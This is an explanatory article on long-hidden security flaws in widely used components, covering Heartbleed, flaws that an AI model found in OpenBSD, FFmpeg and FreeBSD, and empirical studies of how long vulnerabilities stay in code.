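# Latent vulnerabilities in trusted, widely deployed systems

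## What a latent vulnerability in a trusted system is

A latent vulnerability is a security flaw in a system already in use that is unknown to the people who maintain and rely on the system. Such flaws matter most in parts that many systems share, such as the library that encrypts web traffic, the operating system on a server, the chip in a phone, the cipher in a banking standard and, more recently, the AI model behind a product. A flaw in a shared part affects everyone who uses it, and it can go unnoticed for years while the part gains a good reputation. People now use AI models to find old flaws in software, and they also depend on these models as components without knowing all the ways the models can fail.

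### From bug to patch

Software is a long list of instructions that a computer follows literally. Programmers rarely write the whole list themselves. They build programs from components, which are ready-made parts that other people wrote, and most components contain other components. A bug is a mistake in the instructions that makes the program do something its programmers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, like a calendar that shows the wrong day after a leap year.

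A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system break its own security rules, such as the rule that only the account holder may read a mailbox. The flaw may be a bug in code, but it can also be in the layout of a chip or the mathematics of a cipher. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, often a small program. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. The component's maintainers write and publish the patch, and then everyone who runs the component has to install it.

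A vulnerability can exist for years without an exploit, and an exploit can exist without being used in an attack. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures volunteers who have just learned that their code may have a vulnerability that "a report is not a breach". Telling a harmless bug from a vulnerability is harder than the definitions suggest. The Linux kernel developers' policy page, *CVEs*, says that almost any bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when they fix the bug.

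### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security of the whole system. The term describes the component's position and, unlike in ordinary speech, doesn't imply that the component deserves trust. For example, anyone who holds the master key to an apartment building is trusted in this sense, whether they are the caretaker or a thief. A component that will not fail in this way is called trustworthy.

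This use of "trusted" comes from military computing. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense issued the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Its "trusted computing base" covers all the hardware and software that together enforce a system's security rules. The blog post *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (microkerneldude, 2008) describes the Orange Book and its successor, the Common Criteria, as processes for checking that trusted systems deserve that trust.

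In a draft textbook on computer security, Schneider (2007) calls a system trustworthy if it does everything its users expect, does nothing they do not expect, and comes with some compelling basis for believing so. This requirement for evidence matters a great deal for latent flaws, because a component that has not failed yet looks, from the outside, just like one that never will.

A component with a latent vulnerability can be trusted without being trustworthy. People put it in a trusted position because of what they know about it, and they do not know about the flaw. Discovering the flaw reveals that the component was already unsafe.

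### Four dates, and Heartbleed

A flaw's history has four main dates: when someone introduces it, when someone discovers it, when the maintainers release a fix, and when the operator of a particular system installs that fix. All four are unusually well documented for Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL.

OpenSSL protects connections to web servers, mail servers and many other systems. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other machine sends the message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and get back those letters followed by nearly 60,000 characters from the adjacent part of the server's memory. The official advisory, OpenSSL (2014), attributes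 the leak of up to 64 kilobytes to a missing bounds check. The US government's alert, CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, notes that an attacker could repeat the request until the wanted secrets turned up. Those secrets could include passwords and the private keys a site uses to prove its identity. The fix was a single check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds its real length.

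Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, reconstructed the timeline and scanned the web to see who had installed the fix.

| Stage | Heartbleed |
|---|---|
| Introduced | December 31, 2011, in the code; March 14, 2012, in a released version |
| Discovered | March 21, 2014 |
| Fix released | April 7, 2014 |
| Fix installed | From April 7, 2014, at a different time on each system |

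A German graduate student working as an unpaid volunteer wrote the change that caused Heartbleed, and a British consultant approved it, according to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014). The mistake sat in unreleased OpenSSL code for about ten weeks, so the latent period began only at release and lasted two years and one week, until the flaw was discovered. A vulnerability's lifetime runs instead from the change that introduced the flaw to the change that removed it, which for Heartbleed was about two years and three months.

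Sites installed the fix over a period of months. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The hundred most popular sites all had the fix within 48 hours. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable on April 9 and 3.1% on June 4, with most of the improvement in the first two weeks. The true shares were somewhat higher, because the team's scanner had a bug that recorded a site as safe when a test timed out. The team put the rate of these errors at 6.5% to 10.5%. The scanner's bug was not a vulnerability, because it produced wrong results without giving anyone power over another person's machine.

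The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Installing the Heartbleed fix was not enough to make a site safe again, because an attacker might already have copied its private key. Only about 10% of the sites still vulnerable on April 9 replaced their certificates, the files used to verify a site's key, in the following month. Of those, 14% kept the old private key, so the new certificate did not protect them if that key had been stolen.

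Many of the people affected had never chosen OpenSSL and had probably never heard of it, but it was a trusted component of products they owned. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash-register system for pizza shops.

### Latent to whom

A flaw can be latent for one organization while another already knows about it. Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on March 21, and Google fixed its own servers the same day. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, learned of the flaw on March 31, and OpenSSL's own maintainers learned of it on April 1. The security firm Codenomicon then found it without knowing of Google's work, on April 2 according to Durumeric and colleagues or April 3 according to Schneier on Security. Security researchers call this kind of independent find a rediscovery.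 Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, learned of Heartbleed along with the general public on April 7, 17 days after Google fixed its servers.

Attackers can also know about a vulnerability before it is disclosed. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recordings from four sites and found no use of Heartbleed before its announcement on April 7, then attempts from almost 700 sources, beginning less than 24 hours after it. This makes earlier mass exploitation unlikely but doesn't rule out a quiet attack on a few chosen targets. In October 2026, somebody tried to exploit critical flaws in the web programming language PHP four days before their official disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Publishes Mitigation Advice for New RCE Flaw*.

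A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds or attacks it, so called because the maintainers have had zero days to repair it. The term overlaps with "latent" but does not mean the same thing. From April 1 to April 7, the OpenSSL team knew about Heartbleed, so the flaw was no longer latent to them, but users still had no official fix to install.

### Identifiers and severity scores

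Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. A flaw that nobody has found has no identifier, so the CVE list cannot show how many latent vulnerabilities remain. The list also counts known flaws unevenly. Because the Linux kernel team is unsure which bugs are exploitable, it assigns a CVE to any bug fix it identifies as possibly relevant to security, but it assigns none to flaws in versions it no longer supports. A project's high CVE count may therefore reflect its labeling practices as much as its code.

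The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy an attack is with how much it harms confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps running). *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), a record of Heartbleed by the software vendor BellSoft, lists the components of the flaw's score under CVSS version 3.1. An attacker can exploit Heartbleed over the network with little difficulty, without an account on the target or help from a user. This is as easy as the scale allows and contributes 3.9 points. The harm is high for confidentiality and nil for integrity and availability, which contributes another 3.6 points, for a total of 7.5. An equally easy attack that did high harm to all three would score 9.8.

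*CVE-2014-0160* (2014), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates Heartbleed 7.5 ("high") under version 3 of the CVSS severity scale and 5.0 ("medium") under version 2. Neither score reflects how many machines ran OpenSSL, so the same flaw in a library with ten users would have scored the same. The basic score also counts a stolen private key only as a loss of confidentiality, although whoever holds the key may be able to pose as the site.

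### Neighboring problems

Several other problems look like latent vulnerabilities but call for different remedies. A backdoor is a flaw that someone added on purpose, so at least one person has known about it from the start, even if it is hidden from everyone else.

A known flaw can remain on a system after a patch is released because nobody has installed the patch there, as with the servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed in June 2014. Even then, operators may not know that their own systems are affected. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare those who had received a message with those who had not. Notification raised the rate of patching by 47%. Some of these operators had presumably not known that their machines had the flaw, even though it was the most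 famous one of the year.

A design can also be sound when people adopt it and become obsolete later, like a cipher whose keys were long enough to resist attacks by the computers of its day. Nobody made a mistake at the start, so the vulnerability has no date of introduction in the usual sense.

A vulnerability differs from a purely accidental failure in that somebody could cause the failure at will. A server that stops when its disk fills up has a reliability problem, but the same defect is a vulnerability if an attacker can fill the disk. Scans meant only to detect Heartbleed crashed some of HP's devices for managing servers remotely. Those crashes were accidents, but anyone who wanted to shut down the devices could then do so by running the same scans.

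### A defect that nobody believes is dangerous

The definition is hardest to apply when maintainers know about a defect but think no one can exploit it. In July 2014 Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, described a bug in glibc, the basic library that most Linux programs rely on. Glibc set aside slightly too little memory for a file name and wrote a single zero byte past the end of it. Ormandy's research suggested that attackers could use this, but others doubted it because glibc's memory manager had gained checks against this kind of corruption. According to Ormandy (2014), in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit*, skeptics dismissed the report, its severity rating fell, and the repair made little progress. That message, dated August 25, included a working exploit that gave an ordinary user administrator privileges on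 one version of Fedora Linux.

Evans (2014), who worked on the exploit, writes that the attack was decently reliable even though the attacker had poor control over almost everything that mattered. This should perhaps have surprised people less than it did, since Olaf Kirch had described in 1998 how one stray zero byte could let an attacker take over a program. Evans sees a long history of "proclamations of non-exploitability that end up being neither advisable nor correct".

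A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit, whether or not the maintainers believe it. The glibc defect was therefore a vulnerability all along. Its maintainers knew about the defect but not that it was exploitable, so it was latent to them until the demonstration in August. Ormandy had warned them in July, but they did not believe him, so they still did not know, although their ignorance was now harder to excuse. If the skeptics had been right, the defect would have been an ordinary bug, but failing to find an exploit cannot fully prove that none exists.

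Whether someone can use a flaw also depends on the tools available. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that PHP's maintainers had known for two years about the problem behind the October 2026 flaws but at first saw no cause for concern. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) judged that proving the problem exploitable had been at the edge of human ability until AI models made it much easier. A flaw's lifetime is measured from one change in the code to another, so it does not depend on when anyone recognized the danger. Evans advises maintainers who are unsure whether a bug is exploitable to stop arguing about it and ship the fix.

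## Why old and well-reviewed components still hide serious flaws

The glibc maintainers received a report of the defect but doubted it. More often, nobody reports the flaw, even though thousands of people have used the component and some have read its code. Several flaws that came to light in 2026 show how this happens.

Most of these examples come from one search. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview the source code of widely used programs and asked it to find vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* thousands of vulnerabilities they believe are serious, many of them ten or twenty years old. They describe only a few because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% at the time of writing.

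### Conditions that ordinary use never meets

OpenBSD is a free operating system that often runs firewalls and routers. Its developers put security first and audit their code continually. The oldest flaw the model had found by April 2026 was in OpenBSD code from 1998. It let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections.

The code handles lost data. Computers on the internet send data in packets and number the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Originally the receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run from the start. If packet 3 of 10 went missing, the sender had to resend packets 3 to 10, even though 4 to 10 had arrived. Selective acknowledgement, proposed in 1996, lets the receiver report separate ranges, so the sender resends only the missing part. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges it has sent but the receiver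 has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver reports 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, bytes 11 to 14.

When a new report arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list, deletes any hole that the report fills, and adds a hole at the end if the report reveals a new gap. Carlini and colleagues describe three weaknesses that combined here:

- OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
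- If a single report both deleted the only hole and called for a new one, OpenBSD tried to attach the new hole to a list entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed. This looked impossible. The range would have to start no later than the hole did, and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far.
- Byte numbers run to about 4.3 billion and then begin again at zero. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and looked at the sign of the result. This works only if the numbers are less than about 2.1 billion apart.

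A clock face has the same problem. Suppose the hole starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 3 o'clock. Eight o'clock comes both before 1, because 1 is only five hours later, and after 3, because 3 was only five hours earlier. By choosing a start on the far side of the circle, like 8 o'clock, an attacker could make both comparisons true and trigger the supposedly impossible case.

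Real connections never use byte numbers that far apart, so normal traffic would never have caused the crash. The fix, which OpenBSD (2026) released on March 25, rejects ranges that start too early and confirms that the list entry exists before adding to it. A programmer had written the false assumption into an older comment beside the second check: "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)", where p is the list entry and NULL would mean that there isn't one. A reviewer who believed the comment had no reason to check for a missing entry.

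### Harmless code that a later change makes dangerous

FFmpeg is a free library for reading and writing video and audio, and nearly every major video service relies on it. The model found a flaw in its decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups them into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs to read the neighboring one, but only if both are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records which slice each position belongs to.

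Each entry in FFmpeg's slice table can hold a number no higher than 65,535. FFmpeg initially fills the table with 65,535 to mark positions that have no slice yet, but it counts slices with a larger kind of number that has no such limit. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, and empty positions then appear to belong to it. According to the note accompanying the fix (FFmpeg, 2026), each row of the table has a spare position beyond the edge of the picture. The decoder treats this position as a real neighbor and writes up to 88 bytes before the start of the memory it is supposed to use. The fix rejects any slice numbered 65,535 or higher.

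Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to 2003, when FFmpeg first gained the decoder. The clash of numbers became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody refactored the code (reorganized it without intending to change what it does). A reviewer would have been right to approve the marker as safe in 2003, but catching the flaw in 2010 would have required connecting the new arrangement with a choice made seven years earlier. Counted from 2010, the flaw lasted 16 years. It was less dangerous than most of the others in this section. An attacker could use it to crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues think that an exploit that did more would be hard to build.

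Few programs have had more testing than FFmpeg. Much of this testing is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of randomly altered files and watch for crashes. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes two years of fuzzing at Google, on as many as 2,000 processor cores, that led to 1,120 fixes. The 2010 flaw was in the code the whole time. The two engineers did not think they had finished, and advised people not to open untrusted files with FFmpeg until fuzzing stopped finding problems.

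Fuzzing missed the flaw because a fuzzer usually starts from sample files and changes them at random. Jurczyk and Coldwind began with a public collection of videos and FFmpeg's own test files. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, and an ordinary high-definition frame has only about 8,000 macroblocks, so it could not legitimately contain 65,536 slices. Random changes are very unlikely to produce that many slices in one frame, each valid enough for the decoder to continue. Smarter fuzzers keep any file that makes the program run new code, then make further changes to that file. This doesn't help much here because a frame with 1,000 slices runs mostly the same code as a frame with ten.

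Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to an Anthropic figure in a news item that nicolaasjan reposted in *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*. But runs with small slice numbers don't test what the line does when the number is 65,535.

### Copied code whose fix does not travel

FreeBSD, another free operating system, can share files over a network through a service called NFS. An optional module uses a protocol called RPCSEC_GSS to let NFS verify who sent each request. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in this module that is now tracked as CVE-2026-4747.

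To check the signature on a request, FreeBSD first rebuilt the request's header in a 128-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory). Fixed fields took up 32 bytes, which left 96 for the sender's credentials, but FreeBSD accepted credentials of up to 400 bytes and copied them in without checking that they fit. A sender could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer, over data that determines which instructions the processor runs next. FreeBSD copied the credentials before checking the signature, so an attacker needed no account to take over the machine.

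The flaw affected all supported versions, but FreeBSD (2026) confirmed that kernels without the module loaded were safe. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker "anywhere on the internet", but such an attacker could exploit the flaw only on servers that run the module and accept NFS connections from the internet.

MIT had fixed what looks like the same mistake more than eighteen years earlier in its version of Kerberos, a widely used login system. It announced the vulnerability in September 2007 and gave it the maximum severity score of 10 (MIT, 2007). MIT's code also copied credentials of up to 400 bytes into a 128-byte buffer with the same name, "rpchdr".

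Such a close match suggests a common ancestor. Doug Rabson added RPCSEC_GSS to FreeBSD in August 2008, eleven months after MIT's fix, and described the code as based on an old University of Michigan implementation, with many changes. Critics of Anthropic trace MIT's version to the same Michigan code. Rabson put the code into the kernel that November and reported that he had tested it extensively (Rabson 2008, *svn commit*). The developer who fixed the flaw identified the November 2008 change as its origin (markj 2026, *rpcsec_gss*).

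Warnings about a vulnerability go to the people who have the code at the time. CERT/CC (2007), a center that coordinates such warnings, notified the Linux distributor Debian in August 2007, and Debian corrected its copy. FreeBSD's kernel did not yet contain the code, so a check that summer would have found nothing to fix. When the code was added later, the function had a slightly different name, so a search for MIT's name would not have found it. FreeBSD also had a second copy, for programs outside the kernel, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* recommends enlarging the buffer in both.

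### Discovery or recall

The MIT precedent started a dispute over what the AI model had done. Carlini and colleagues argue that the model could not have found the flaw from memory, because nobody had written about it before. They add that no human took part after the initial request.

flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) argues the opposing case. It claims that the model's training data contained MIT's 2007 fix, so the model retrieved the flaw rather than discovering it. It also argues that the feat was not unusual. After FreeBSD announced the flaw, the security company AISLE tested eight freely downloadable models, and all eight detected it. Another group used an older Claude model to build two working exploits in about four hours. But both groups already knew there was a flaw to find, and one of AISLE's eight models, after detecting the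 flaw, classified it as unexploitable.

In an April 2026 email replying to the blog, Nicholas Carlini said he had written the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and had used it on FreeBSD. The model found the flaw, ranked it as the most severe of its results, and then wrote the exploit by itself in a second scaffold. Carlini added that Anthropic had meant to show off the exploit rather than the detection.

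flyingpenguin offers no evidence about the training data, but it would be surprising if the data lacked a security notice that had been on the public web since 2007. Anthropic's general argument is therefore too strong for this case. The model could not have read about the FreeBSD flaw, but it could easily have read about its twin. It still had to recognize the same mistake in a different project, which no human expert with access to the same notice had reported in 17 years. Training a similar model without MIT's notice would be a way to separate memory from reasoning, and neither side reports having tried it. If the critics are right, the case is even better evidence that fixes do not travel, since everything needed to find the flaw had been public since before FreeBSD copied the code.

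### Code that everyone assumes somebody checked

Anthropic later published the email that reported the FreeBSD flaw. The email put the chance that the report was right at about 99%, but Carlini still had trouble believing it, because such a plain mistake "feels like something that would have been caught".

FreeBSD's kernel had a feature that detects buffer overflows by placing a known value next to a buffer and checking whether it has changed. But the developers had chosen a setting that protects only functions with buffers of text characters, and the buffer in this flaw held integers. Carlini and colleagues built a working exploit, but they write that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the code alone.

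Security researcher Niels Provos wrote the faulty OpenBSD code as a PhD student, 27 years before the flaw was found. When he heard about the discovery, he checked who had made the mistake and found it was his own. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, Provos says most hackers would not have bothered with the code because they would have assumed that others had already searched it for flaws.

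The assumption that an old, trusted component is safe can sustain itself. Reviewers sensibly spend their time elsewhere because of the component's age and reputation, and it then grows older and more reputable without anyone reviewing it.

In January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers fixed twelve vulnerabilities at once, some of which dated from 1998. Those were about sixteen years old when Heartbleed made OpenSSL front-page news, and they stayed in the code for almost twelve more years. Many people examined OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but evidently they did not examine every part closely enough. Anthropic (2026) lists a later OpenSSL flaw, rated critical, in the routine that verifies signed messages. If a message arrives with an empty list of digest algorithms (the methods used to summarize the message before signing it), the routine releases memory that the calling program still owns. A genuine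 signed message would normally name at least one such algorithm.

### The many-eyes argument

All of these components are open source, so anyone may read their code. In his 1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known reason to expect such code to be reliable: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Raymond argues that people who read popular code know different things and work in different ways, so a bug that baffles almost everyone will be obvious to somebody. If each reader independently has a chance *p* of noticing a flaw, the chance that all *n* readers miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even when *p* is only 1%, that chance falls from 37% with a hundred readers to less than 1% with five hundred.

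The argument needs several premises:

- People read the code, rather than only using it.
- Each reader has a realistic chance of recognizing the flaw.
- Different readers miss different things.
- The code stays as it was when they read it.
- News of a flaw reaches everyone who has a copy.

The FreeBSD flaw probably survived because too few people read the code. Seeing that 400 bytes do not fit into 96 takes little skill, and Carlini and colleagues call the flaw relatively straightforward. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that people have already found almost all the trivial bugs in heavily audited software. No one can prove that the function went unread for 17 years, but careful readers must have been rare.

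The OpenBSD code, on the other hand, did have readers. Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), two researchers at the security company Check Point, studied the function that contained Provos's mistake in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*. They noticed that the list of holes could grow to about 32,000 entries. OpenBSD had to walk through the list to add each new entry, so an attacker could slow the machine badly by making the list very long. OpenBSD's developers responded by limiting the list to 128 holes. The researchers did not report the other flaw in the function, which could also disable a machine. Presumably they missed it, as did the developers who then edited the function. Seeing it required putting three facts together. If only one reader in 100,000 would do that, there is a 99% chance that a thousand readers would all miss the flaw.

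Google's 2,000 processor cores all did much the same thing to FFmpeg, starting from similar sample files, so they provided far less variety than 2,000 different reviewers would have. Varied searches do seem to help. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort) counts eight security notices that FreeBSD published in April 2026, and attributes three to Anthropic's search and another three to AISLE's own system. AISLE has a commercial interest in the comparison, but if its count is right, two AI searches of the same operating system found different flaws, and neither came close to finding everything. Code can also change after it is reviewed. FFmpeg's 2010 refactoring made every earlier review of the marker out of date.

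MIT's experience in 2007 is the best evidence for Raymond's view. An outside security company found the flaw. MIT's first patch still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, apparently because it didn't account for the 32 bytes of fixed fields. Three engineers at the University of Michigan and Sun Microsystems noticed, and MIT published a corrected patch the next day. The bug was shallow once people were looking at it. But FreeBSD later adopted code with the same mistake and didn't benefit from any of this work.

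These cases cannot show how often review by many people fails, because they come from searches for flaws that everyone had missed. An estimate would also have to count the 1,120 fixes in FFmpeg and all the mistakes that reviewers caught before release. More readers, and more varied ones, make it more likely that someone will find a given flaw, but this does not show that a particular old component has had enough of them.

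Carlini and colleagues repeat Raymond's saying in their conclusion, with AI models now supplying many of the eyeballs. To address the shortage of readers, their method has a model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then work through the files, starting with the highest rated. A low rating can still delay a file's review, but nobody has to find the time to read it. But copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand different people. Somebody also has to fix what they find. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629.

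## How long flaws stay hidden

Flaws that last 16 or 27 years attract attention because they are unusual. Researchers who date thousands of flaws find average lifetimes of roughly two to four years, with a minority that last much longer. The averages depend heavily on what the researchers count and how they date it, and they leave out flaws that nobody has found.

### Dating a mistake

Programmers usually keep their code in Git, which records every change as a dated entry called a commit. Researchers measure a flaw's lifetime by finding the commit that fixed it, tracing back to the commit that introduced it, and calculating the time between the two.

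Even the first step excludes many flaws, because Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, could match only about half of the CVEs in eleven open-source projects to a fix. The second step, finding the commit that introduced the flaw, is harder. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line, so a researcher can run it on the lines that the fix altered to get a list of candidate commits. But the last commit to change a line may only have renamed something in it. And if the mistake was a missing check, the fix may consist entirely of new lines, which have no history.

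Suppose a fix from 2020 alters three lines, two last edited in 2010 and one in 2018. Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), would take the latest date, 2018, and report a lifetime of at least two years. Alexopoulos and colleagues would average the dates, weighting each commit by how often "blame" points to it. This gives (2 × 2010 + 2018) / 3, or about 2012.7, and a lifetime of about 7.3 years. If the flaw dates from 2010, its true lifetime is ten years and both figures are too low. The averaging method only needs its overestimates and underestimates to cancel out over many flaws.

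Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on 1,171 CVEs whose origins others had already traced. The latest-date method's estimates were 347 days too short on average, and the averaging method's were 117 days too long. Estimates for individual flaws were unreliable, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The team estimates a margin of error of about 395 days for an average of 20 flaws and 176 days for an average of 100.

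When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit that introduced it. A developer who understands the bug can identify that commit better than a formula can, but Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found the tag on only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix. Under kernel rules described in Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), people who report bugs found with AI are now expected to include the tag.

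Some flaws, like the one in FFmpeg that a later refactoring made dangerous, don't have a single starting date. One kernel CVE covers mistakes made over eight years in several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers, and Alexopoulos and colleagues count its age from the earliest one.

The Git record also limits how old a Linux bug can appear to be. Linux moved to Git in April 2005, and older code entered the record in one large first commit. Alexopoulos and colleagues dropped flaws traced to that commit from their test data because the flaws' true age was unknown. The oldest bug in Qu's data lasted 20.7 years, the full length of the Git record when Qu collected the data, so it may well be older.

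### What the large studies found

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated lifetimes for 5,436 CVEs in projects such as Linux, Firefox, OpenSSL and PHP. Li and Paxson covered more projects but examined fewer flaws in most of them. Qu searched two decades of kernel history for "Fixes:" tags and found 125,183 pairs of a bug and its fix.

| Study | Sample | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime | Long-lived flaws |
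|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 CVEs, 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years | 30% over 5.3 years |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs, 682 projects | not reported | 1.2 years (median of the projects' medians) | a third over 3 years |
| Qu | 125,183 bugs, Linux kernel | 2.1 years | 0.7 years | 13.5% over 5 years |

In both studies that report a mean and a median, the mean is well above the median because a few very old flaws raise it. The oldest flaw in Li and Paxson's study, an information leak in MIT's Kerberos, had been in the code for more than 21 years when MIT fixed it in January 2016.

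Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits the flaws' lifetimes well, except for the very oldest flaws. On this curve, the share of flaws still unfixed *t* days after their introduction is e^(−*t*/1501), where 1,501 days is the mean lifetime. Half are fixed after 1,041 days and about 70% after five years. The curve describes only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed, so it cannot predict what share of all flaws will be fixed by those times.

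The average lifetime of a flaw varied widely between projects, from 2.1 years in Chromium (the code behind Google's Chrome browser) to 4.7 in Linux, 7.1 in OpenSSL and 8.7 in Tcpdump (a tool for recording network traffic). Severe flaws do not seem to surface sooner than mild ones. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity score and its lifetime (−0.06, where 0 means none and −1 means the more severe flaw always had the shorter life).

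### Why the averages disagree

Qu studied the Linux kernel, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did, but found that documented bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, less than half of their figure. This is probably mainly because Qu counted bugs of every kind, including many that no attacker could use. The average for vulnerabilities alone could be quite different. Only 158 of Qu's records had a CVE number, but that count must miss many real vulnerabilities, since recent kernel releases have each fixed hundreds of CVEs. Qu's program worked from commit messages, which may not mention an identifier that the kernel team assigned later.

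Li and Paxson's figure is low partly because they dated flaws cautiously. For 6.5% of CVEs their method gave a lifetime of under ten days, and when they checked these cases they found that somebody had recently edited the same code for another reason. They also gave each project equal weight, so a small web application with one flaw counts as much as Linux with hundreds. Equal weighting can also raise the result. It increases the mean from 4.1 to 5.3 years in the data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, because several of their smaller projects had especially old flaws.

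Other studies measure different periods. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025), which covers a large collection of Java components, measures the time from the first release that contained a flaw to the first release without it. For Heartbleed, this would leave out the ten weeks before release. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gives a median of 34 days for the time needed to create a patch. Quoting that figure as the lifetime of a vulnerability would leave out nearly all the time when nobody knew about it.

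The studies also disagree about whether some kinds of flaw stay hidden longer than others. Li and Paxson found a median life of 230 days for SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into something like a search box, and 781 days for buffer overflows. Alexopoulos and colleagues found differences between types when they pooled all their projects, but not when they looked at Linux, Firefox or Chromium separately. They explain that projects differ in which flaws they tend to have and how long those flaws last. If the projects where flaws last longest also have many memory errors, memory errors will look hard to find even if they are no harder to find than other flaws in the same project. Ordinary coding errors such as infinite loops had the longest average life of six categories in the pooled data, at 4.8 years, but the shortest in Firefox, at 2.0 years.

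Qu looked at a single project and still found large differences:

| Type of kernel bug | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Integer overflow | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| Use after free | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Buffer overflow | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| Null dereference | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |

A race condition causes trouble only when two tasks run in an unlucky order, perhaps once in a million attempts, so testers are likely to miss it. A null dereference, in which the program follows an address that leads nowhere, usually causes an obvious crash. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that timing flaws stayed hidden longest in Linux, at 5.2 years on average, although the differences between types in their smaller sample could have been due to chance.

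Race conditions probably do stay hidden longer than other kernel bugs, but how much longer is uncertain. Qu sorted bugs by keywords in their commit messages, and the eight types listed cover only about 13% of the bugs. Mixing bugs from different parts of the kernel could also skew the comparison, because average lifetimes range from 1.1 years in one heavily tested part to 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars. If race conditions are more common in the neglected parts, neglect explains some of their longer lifetimes.

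### Why recent code looks safer

Kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, according to Qu, while those introduced in 2018 lasted 1.7 years and those from 2022 lasted 0.8. This drop may overstate progress, because Qu collected the data in January 2026, when no bug from 2022 could have been more than about four years old. Qu warns that the data are right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before some lifetimes had ended.

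A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws to a program every year and never get any better or worse. Of each year's flaws, testers find 40 after one year, 30 after five years and 30 after fifteen. A researcher who looks at the record in 2026 would see this:

| Year of the code | Flaws found by 2026 | Average lifetime of those found | Share of those found within one year | Still hidden |
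|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.4 years | 40% | 0 |
| 2018 | 70 | 2.7 years | 57% | 30 |
| 2022 | 40 | 1.0 year | 100% | 60 |

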